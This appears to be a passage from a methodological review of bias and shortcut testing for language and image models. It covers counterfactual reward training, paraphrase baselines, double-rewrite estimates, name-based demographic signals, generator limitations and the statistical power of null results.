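Demir, Shen and colleagues made one such comparison in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), looking mainly at the advice people get from a model rather than the model's decisions about them. They found that standard alignment training improved a model's responses overall but widened the differences in response quality between demographic groups. In this training, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the language model learns to produce more responses like the high-scoring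 ones.

The team fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no person. They then trained it on pairs of requests that differed only in the stated race or gender, such as "I'm a white person" and "I'm a black person" followed by the same question about saving money. The version given standard training had the largest gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions of all the versions tested. Its open-ended answers also got the lowest ratings for consistency of advice, tone and assumed ability, and for avoiding needless comments on race or gender.

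The reward model was partly responsible. When the team gave it the same response under both prompts, it scored the response higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8%. A constant preference for one prompt doesn't affect training, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But the white prompt raised the score more for responses that the language model had originally written for a white person (0.331) than for those written for a Black person (0.153). Half the difference, about 0.09, is a bonus for matching a response to the group in the prompt. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. Training therefore rewards the language model for answering the two groups differently.

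This experiment doesn't confirm that safety training caused the preferences in hiring. The reward model favoured white and male prompts, which is the opposite of the hiring preferences, and it scored advice rather than making decisions about candidates. The starting model was also consistent partly because it was unhelpful. The experiment shows that reward training can create group differences, but not how large they are in commercial models.

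To reduce the differences, the team added a penalty for pairs in which race or gender should not matter. They call the goal counterfactual invariance. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the model's responses to them, r the reward score, and τ a program that swaps words such as "she" and "he". The most successful version minimises

½ ( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )² + ½ ( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )²,

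where E is the average over sampled responses. Each bracket compares both sets of responses under the same prompt, so a constant preference for one prompt cancels out. Different wording carries no penalty if the scores match. The penalty doesn't apply where the attribute should matter, as in a request for notable female filmmakers.

This version got the highest ratings for its open-ended answers and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but the gap still grew, only more slowly. When the training also included requests where race or gender should matter, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was as large as with standard training.

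The yes-or-no tests also missed some differences. A simpler method, which made the model's word probabilities more similar across the two prompts, did well on those tests but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", the model trained this way listed gender inclusion among her main duties, but it didn't list it for the male executive.

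## How much of the change comes from the rewriting itself?

The two texts compared in a text test always differ in wording as well as in the attribute, and the wording difference alone can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues used 919 medical exam questions, described in the first section, in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase of part of one sentence. The difference between these rates could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

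A larger version, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.04), so gender probably had some effect on this model. But the difference is only 1.4 percentage points, and reporting only the 7.4% would make the effect look about five times as large.

### One attribute, many wordings

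Yang and colleagues argue that no edit to a text changes only the intended attribute. To describe a patient as female, a tester can write "female" in the first line, change the pronouns or change the name. Each option also changes which words appear, how common they are and how the sentences read, and the model responds to all these changes together.

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when one treatment comes in several versions. The tutorial *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some also use formula. "The effect of breastfeeding on a baby's weight" has a single value only if all these versions have the same effect, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. This condition often fails for language models because their answers depend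 on wording. "The effect of the patient's gender" is therefore not well defined until the tester specifies how the text expresses gender.

A tester could restrict the claim to one exact edit, or repeat the test with many wordings and check that the result holds. Yang and colleagues instead average the effect over the wordings they have and test whether it is larger than the effect of a harmless rewording.

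### A paraphrase of the same size

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a patient's message, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. It changed 14% of its answers when paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens. A gender swap that alters 3% of a text would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase that alters 20%.

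To match the two, the team measures the share of tokens that each edit changes. GPT-5.2 then makes up to 50 attempts to paraphrase the original so that the share changed is within half a percentage point of the edit's. In one message about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

For each case i, the test then computes

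Δᵢ = d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(xᵢ, xᵢ″),

where xᵢ is the original, xᵢ′ the version with the attribute changed, xᵢ″ the paraphrase, and d the distance between the model's outputs on two texts. If the attribute matters no more than the rewording, Δ should average zero or less. Some cases are much easier to tip than others, so comparing both edits on the same case removes a lot of noise.

Setting d to 1 for a changed answer and 0 otherwise gives the flip rate, which misses a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 but counts one from 0.51 to 0.49 in full. Yang and colleagues prefer measures that use the probabilities themselves, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

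JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where m is the average of p and q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that StylEx also uses. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for completely different ones. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 scores 0.021 and the fall from 0.51 to 0.49 scores 0.0003, so the change that the flip rate misses is about 70 times as large.

In the team's simulations, this measure reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates usually missed. However, it requires the probability of each possible answer. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and they mean little for long, open-ended responses.

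### Older findings, tested again

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced language models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on two sizes of Llama 3.1, using 100 cases and three yes-or-no questions. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations. With five measures of change, this made

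4 edits × 3 questions × 2 models × 5 measures = 120 tests.

Only five showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

Asking the same question repeatedly would have been a simpler baseline, but it isn't strict enough. The edits changed answers more than repetition did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and 12 of those 14 no longer stood out against paraphrases. (The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.)

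These results don't rule out an effect of gender. A hundred cases is a small sample, and a paraphrase can also change the meaning. For example, a "fairly" intense ache may sound slightly worse than a "somewhat" intense one. Such changes make the baseline too high, so real effects are harder to detect.

Q-Pain, published in 2021, is a set of cases about treating pain. In the original study, GPT-2, now a very old model, refused treatment to some groups, especially Asian men, more often than to others. Yang and colleagues found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups. In four of the five, paraphrasing one group's cases also significantly changed the probability of refusal.

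This overlap doesn't rule out an effect of race, since race and wording could both matter. A direct comparison between Asian and white men is more informative. When the team added an irrelevant sentence to the white patients' cases, GPT-2 seemed significantly less likely to recommend treatment for the Asian patients. When they paraphrased the white patients' cases instead, the difference almost vanished (from −0.087 to −0.004 on the log-odds scale). The apparent effect of race depended on the control text.

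Newer models show little sign of the original pattern. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on the Q-Pain cases and six new ones. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings differed by less than one point out of ten. The opioid results were less precise, and the data in one part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

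Yang and colleagues found one effect that remained clear after comparison with paraphrases. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the person's gender. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far more than chance could explain. That would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%, but the models were rarely so undecided. The swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The models use gender as a cue for occupation, but it rarely changed their answers on this task.

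### Rewriting a text twice

A paraphrase shows how large the effects of rewriting are, while another method tries to cancel them. Language models often make changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting spelling mistakes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore has GPT-4o rewrite each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. It compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both texts have corrected spelling. The 2023 melanoma audit compared two generated images with each other for a similar reason.

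The team used this method to test reward models. If R is the reward model's score and y is a text that has the attribute,

effect = R(y with the attribute removed and then restored) − R(y with the attribute removed).

For a text without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

The first experiment used an attribute that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. The team added typos only to the reviews that did. One review received these scores:

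| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten once | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten twice | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the team added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

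Reber and colleagues then used RATE to test several leading reward models. They found a much smaller effect of length than when they simply compared the scores of long and short answers. Many people suspect such models of favouring long answers, but the team suggests that this supposed bias may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison.

An example in the RATE paper gives some reason to doubt the method's estimates. A short list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and the version it then shortened again scored 0.163. RATE's estimate of the effect of length is therefore 0.010, while a single rewrite would give 0.040. But the shortened list was still wordier than the original and included an explanation where the original had only "Smaller form factors available". If that happens often, the two rewrites differ too little in length,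 and RATE underestimates the effect.

The team's proof that RATE works assumes that the unwanted changes follow the same pattern in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on the attribute. Correcting typos plausibly satisfies both assumptions, but lengthening a text may not, since GPT-4o can add information when lengthening it and keep some of that information when shortening it again.

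### Is it enough to test the direction?

One reply to Yang and colleagues is that random sensitivity to wording should flip decisions equally often in both directions, so it cancels out in a test of whether flips favor one direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* uses such a test.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why this reply has force. They reran identical prompts and found that a clinical model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If f₁ and f₂ are these rates for the two versions of a case, and δ is the difference in the probability of a "yes", then

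expected flip rate = ½ (f₁ + f₂) + δ².

Suppose a model approves one version of a loan application with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6. Running the same version twice would give different decisions 49% of the time, averaged over the two versions. Comparing one version with the other raises this only to 50%, because the increase is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, 0.1² = 0.01. But in 1,000 such comparisons, we would expect the model to approve only the second version in 300 and only the first in 200. McNemar's test on these counts gives χ² = 100² / 500 = 20. If the two versions were equally likely to be approved, a value at least this large would occur about eight times in a million.

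A flip rate no higher than the baseline is therefore weak evidence that an attribute has no effect. This applies to the 14.9% and 14.1% for the medical questions, though a question with four possible diagnoses has no obvious direction to test. The same problem weakens another of Yang and colleagues' results. In DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people, describing someone as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average. The team concluded that the effects of this and 13 other changes of race, gender or age could not be distinguished from those of paraphrasing, but their measures ignored direction. If the paraphrases shifted answers just as far but in random directions, a consistent shift of 1.00 would still be good evidence of an effect.

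A test of direction can't remove wording effects that are consistent in direction, and the Q-Pain results show that such effects exist. The Q-Pain tests took direction into account, but paraphrasing still significantly shifted GPT-2's probability of refusal in 18 of 28 comparisons. Adding the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed" also shifted it significantly for all eight groups of patients. If such wording appeared with only one group, a test of direction would count its effect as discrimination.

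Using independent rewriters can help separate the effect of a writer's background from the effect of the rewriting. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two language models rewrite complaints about banks and lenders in the styles of 36 kinds of writer, who varied in age, place, education and social class. Each model then decided what the customer should receive in its own rewrites, and a third model did the same for both sets. An effect of the writer's background should appear in both sets, while a quirk of one rewriter should appear only in that model's rewrites.

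For the third model, the only one Priest analysed in this way, effects shared by both rewriters explained only 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles got slightly more generous outcomes, but the share receiving money differed by at most half a percentage point. By contrast, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time. An individual customer's outcome therefore depended more on chance details of wording than on the social group the style suggested.

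Some of these differences may come from facts that changed in the rewriting. Two other language models checked a sample of the rewrites for fact changes that could affect the outcome. One found such a change in 3.3% of the sample, and the other in 11.7%.

### What else a first name signals

Replacing a name changes only a word or two, but a name suggests several things about a person. If the model's output changes, comparing it with the output for a paraphrase or a second rewrite can't identify which of those things caused the change.

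*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that Americans were more likely to see a name as Black if less educated Black mothers often chose it, as with DaShawn and Tanisha, than if highly educated Black mothers did, as with Jalen and Nia. Five later surveys in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that such names signal both race and class. A tester who picks the names most strongly associated with Black Americans may therefore also be picking names that suggest a poorer background. If a model then rejects DaShawn more often than Greg, it may be responding to race, class or both.

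Names also suggest age. One widely used list comes from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979, so its names now suggest someone about 50. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence by choosing between two first names. The models more often chose names that were older, more popular, more associated with white people and less typically male, and age and popularity each affected the choice more than race did. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) reports that the number of tokens in a name also affects how language models respond.

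Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group so that one odd name doesn't determine the result. This doesn't help if all the names in a group signal the same class. To reduce that problem, a tester can choose Black and white names that suggest similar education and income, using names that researchers have already surveyed people about, such as those in Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*. But Gaddis found that the Black names that suggest more education are also weaker signals of race. A smaller difference between matched names could therefore mean that class explained part of the original effect, or that the names no longer signaled to the model that the person was Black.

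Another option is to signal race differently, as Karvonen and Marks did with colleges, but the choice of signal can change the conclusion. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for health, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts, signalling the user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label.

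Adding a name changed the answers in almost the same way whether the name was typically Black or white, with a correlation of about 0.99 between the two sets of changes, so most of the effect evidently came from adding a name at all. For eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, Black users appeared to get higher salary figures or more "yes" answers with at least one signal of race, and the opposite with another. A tester using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the racial difference in 32% of cases.

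## Which shortcuts can these tests miss?

The tests of names, dialects and other signals could give conflicting results about race only because researchers had decided to test race. Such tests can't find a shortcut that nobody thought of. In general, before anyone learns of a shortcut, a person or program must propose the attribute, the generator must produce inputs in which it varies, and an observer must recognise what changed. Searches that start from the prediction, such as StylEx, don't need a proposal but still depend on the generator and the observer.

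### Attributes that nobody proposes

Prabhu and colleagues describe LANCE's five kinds of caption edit as "by no means exhaustive". They don't cover lighting or camera angle, for example, though a user could add these. Working from captions narrows the search further. The team chose captions because they keep the main features of a photograph and leave out irrelevant detail, but many shortcuts are in that detail. A caption of a chest X-ray would probably not mention the metal token that helped to identify the hospital.

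The pipeline that Arcuschin and colleagues built for language models draws its attributes from 30 texts per task, or 1 to 2% of the data. In a random sample of that size, an attribute present in 1% of texts would have a 26% chance of appearing, and one present in 5% would have a 79% chance. The pipeline does somewhat better than random sampling by choosing texts from different groups, and its language model can also generate attributes that none of the texts contain. But a model instructed to imagine a biased human is more likely to generate a familiar prejudice than an unusual shortcut in the target model. The hiring task also uses only one job description, for software engineering, so it can't show whether the preference for women would reverse for another job.

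The published results make it hard to tell which attributes the pipeline tested on which model. In the tables, "n.s." can mean either that an attribute had no significant effect or that the pipeline never proposed it for that model. In the hiring table, 45 of the 68 cells without a reported effect have this label. (The caption gives the share across all three tasks as 17%, which doesn't match the tables.) It would clearly be wrong to read "n.s." as "gender has no effect" for QwQ-32B, which has "n.s." in all four rows for a preference for men but effects of 3.7 and 3.1 points in two rows for a preference for women.

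A single run can also miss a shortcut that another run finds. When the team ran the loan test on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, a gender preference appeared in all five runs, but a preference for fluent English appeared in only four.

### The cost of a longer list

A tester can propose more attributes, but each addition makes the others harder to detect. With one attribute, the usual significance threshold is 0.05. With 100, the Bonferroni correction lowers it to 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. If a test has n pairs and a share d of them flip, the smallest effect it will detect 80% of the time is roughly

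(z + 0.84) × √(d / n),

where z is how many standard errors a result must be from zero. It is 1.96 at the 0.05 threshold and 3.48 at 0.0005.

With 1,600 pairs, 20% of which flip, the smallest detectable effect rises from 3.1 percentage points when one attribute is tested to 4.8 when 100 are. The median effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found was 3.1 points. A true effect of 3 points would have a 77% chance of detection if its attribute were tested alone, but a 21% chance if that attribute were one of 100.

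That comparison gives every attribute the same number of pairs. With a fixed budget of 16,000 pairs to divide between them, the trade-off is steeper:

| Attributes | Pairs for each | Threshold | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 0.05 | 1 point |
| 10 | 1,600 | 0.005 | 4 points |
| 100 | 160 | 0.0005 | 15 points |

Testers can reduce this problem by screening many attributes on part of the data, then testing the few with the strongest effects on fresh inputs and correcting only for those few. The screening may still miss weak effects.

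### Combinations the generator can't draw

Combinations that would expose a shortcut, where a cue appears without its usual label, are often rare in the generator's training data too, which can make them hard to generate. *RADIANCE* (2026), which proposes a way to draw unusual objects, explains that a generator may draw dolphins and thorns well but tends to produce an ordinary dolphin when asked for one with thorns, because ordinary dolphins are so much more common in the training data.

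*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2025) surveys such failures and reports that models which handle negation, counting or spatial relations separately often fail when a prompt combines them. The survey attributes this partly to training data that almost never state what is absent from a picture. Shortcut tests often need to remove something, such as the water jets from a fireboat or the collapsed lung from an X-ray with a chest drain.

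The newest generators do better but still fail often. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 801 deliberately hard prompts. Some contradict common sense, such as one for a football team celebrating its defeat. Google's Nano Banana Pro met every requirement on 27.8% of the prompts, and the open model FLUX.2 dev did so on 3.6%. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 23.0%, up from 7.0% for the first model in its series. Many of the edits in a shortcut test are easier than these prompts, so the scores don't predict how often those edits would fail.

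GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. GPT-6 Astra, which drew the scenes by writing code, scored 38.4%, but its pictures were less attractive. If those pictures also look less like photographs, a photo classifier may fail on them for that reason alone.

A shortcut is especially hard to find when the generator has learned the same correlation as the target model. Asked for a dolphin with thorns, for example, the generator may draw an ordinary dolphin. If the tester doesn't notice, the target model's answer stays the same and the thorns seem not to matter. If the tester notices and discards the picture, the test ends up with few examples of the rarest combinations.

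### Stereotypes and refusals

Generators also fill in details that the prompt leaves open, often with stereotypes. The LANCE edit that turned a woman into a lifeguard also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" changed their apparent race. Prabhu and colleagues inspected all their edited images for such problems and removed eight more.

A generator's stereotypes can hide a shortcut as well as create a false one. Suppose a classifier recognises male lifeguards but not female ones. If the generator draws nearly every lifeguard as a man, the classifier will do well on the test. When prompts didn't mention gender, the generators tested in *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) drew mostly men as athletes, CEOs and police officers, and mostly women as nurses and librarians. Light skin was the most common in most occupations.

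Editing a real portrait can also change traits that the instruction doesn't mention. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three recent open editors on 84 portraits with 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a cleaner. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender. According to automatic judges, the editors lightened the skin in 62 to 71% of edits overall, including 72 to 75% of edits for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people. The apparent race changed in 14% of edits for Indian people and 1% for white people. Human raters also found that the change in skin tone depended on race, but they saw less lightening overall, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

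The human ratings also showed that some edits had barely worked. People gave one editor, Step1X-Edit, an average of 2.97 out of 5 for carrying out the instructions, while the automatic judges gave it 3.90 for the same images. In a shortcut test, an edit that changes nothing will not change the target model's answer. If an automatic check accepts the edit, the tester will count the unchanged answer as evidence that the attribute has no influence.

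Some generators return no image for certain prompts. According to *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Nano Banana 2 returned none for 44.0% of prompts about race and 29.9% of those about religion, including some neutral ones. GPT Image 2 returned none for only 0.3% of all prompts. A tester who uses a generator that often refuses will have the least data on some of the attributes that matter most for fairness.

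### Changes that nobody can name

Even when an edit works and changes the prediction, someone still has to recognise what changed in the picture. In LANCE, the vehicles that affected "seat belt" predictions were barely perceptible, but the team knew to look for them because the edited captions named them. A search that produces only pictures has no captions to help people find the change.

Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that editing through language may exclude changes that are hard to put into words. A scanner's characteristic noise is one example. If the dataset records which scanner took each image, a generator can learn the difference from those labels without anyone describing it. But this works only for properties that someone recorded. A generator can also omit subtle features from its images, as happened with signs of retinal disease until StylEx trained its generator with the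 classifier.

### Searching without a list

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, tried to find attributes that nobody had proposed. Their program looks for a direction in the generator's code that strongly affects the target model. It draws N images at evenly spaced points along a direction and calculates

variation = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σᵢ | pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ |,

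where pᵢ is the target model's prediction for image i. The program then adjusts the direction to increase this number. For a gender classifier, the easiest solution would be to turn men into women, so the program adds a penalty for directions close to gender. It can do the same for attributes that the tester already knows about.

With age, glasses, pose and smiling excluded in this way, the search found that lighting and baldness or hair length affected gender classifiers. For other classifiers, it found the shade of a cat's fur, the number of beds in a bedroom, the layout of a conference room, and whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower. Few testers would have listed these. But they aren't necessarily shortcuts. The Eiffel Tower is a tower, so a classifier may reasonably be more confident about it.

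Ten people named the attribute in each series of images, with "cannot tell" as an option. For the cats, towers and rooms, the most common answers matched the attributes above. But in one of the four tests on faces, the most common answer was age, which the search was supposed to avoid.

The tests with planted shortcuts are less encouraging. On two sets of simple images, the direction the search found had an average similarity of 0.23 and 0.17 to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. Two random directions would average 0.26, because the generators' codes had only ten numbers. These scores may understate the method, since different directions can produce similar pictures, and it did avoid the target attribute better than rival methods. But the scores don't show that it reliably finds a planted shortcut. On faces, where the code has 512 numbers, the averages were 0.06 and 0.17, compared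 with about 0.04 by chance.

The search is also limited to attributes the generator has learned to vary. Li and Xu suggest training the generator on the classifier's own training images or on a larger, more varied collection. They also found that some directions mixed attributes, such as lighting with beards.

### Having a model write the list

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, used a vision-language model to write a much longer list. Their system, DiffEx, gives the model a few example images, and the model lists attributes at several levels of detail, such as "beak", "beak colour" and "yellow". DiffEx then uses a diffusion model to edit the images, testing the broad groups first. It keeps those that most affect the classifier and tries more specific attributes within them.

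DiffEx found that adding a collar made a pet classifier more likely to label the animal a dog, perhaps because more of the dogs in its training photographs wore collars. This is a plausible shortcut that a person might not have listed. For an age classifier, DiffEx also distinguished between types of beard and tested combinations of features. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone had little effect, but changing both made the classifier predict a much younger age.

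The DiffEx paper lists ten attributes for each of six tasks, compared with three to eight for StylEx. The StylEx lists seem to come from the 2021 StylEx paper, which tested different classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show that DiffEx finds more of the attributes a given classifier uses. DiffEx also drops any broad group of attributes that has little effect by itself, so it can miss attributes that matter only in combination.

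DiffEx's names for its edits make the results easier to read but aren't always right. In one study, 35 people saw each edit with DiffEx's name for it and chose the best description from four options. They agreed with the name 88.4% of the time. For StylEx they saw only the picture, so its 76.5% doesn't compare well with DiffEx's score. In another study, 50 people rated how well the edits left other attributes unchanged, and the average ratings were only about 3.2 out of 5.

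In the 2024 version of *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's list may miss important features, especially in specialised fields. Learned dictionaries of visual features, such as the 6,144 directions that exposed the fireboat shortcut, can suggest attributes that no language model would list. But a tester can't learn much from a label like "hertfordshire".

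### What a null result rules out

A test that finds no shortcuts is weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a classifier has a serious shortcut. If it does, there is a 60% chance that someone proposes that shortcut, a 70% chance that the generator then produces it properly, and an 80% chance that the tester then detects and recognises it. The test would find the shortcut about 34% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8), so finding nothing should lower the tester's estimate only from 30% to about 22%.

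A null result can be much stronger evidence about one attribute. If the tester starts with the same 30% estimate that the classifier relies on the background, and the test would detect that reliance 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate to 2%. But the test can be that sensitive only if the number of pairs is large enough and someone has checked that the edits worked.

These tests can also miss small effects. Suppose a language model makes decisions on 1,600 pairs of loan applications, and 160 pairs flip in each direction. The average effect is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 percentage points either way. The attribute therefore probably doesn't shift approval rates by more than that for applications and edits like these. It could still have a smaller effect, or opposite effects in different groups of applicants. The test also doesn't measure the effects of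 other attributes, including any that the tester dropped because the edits had side effects.
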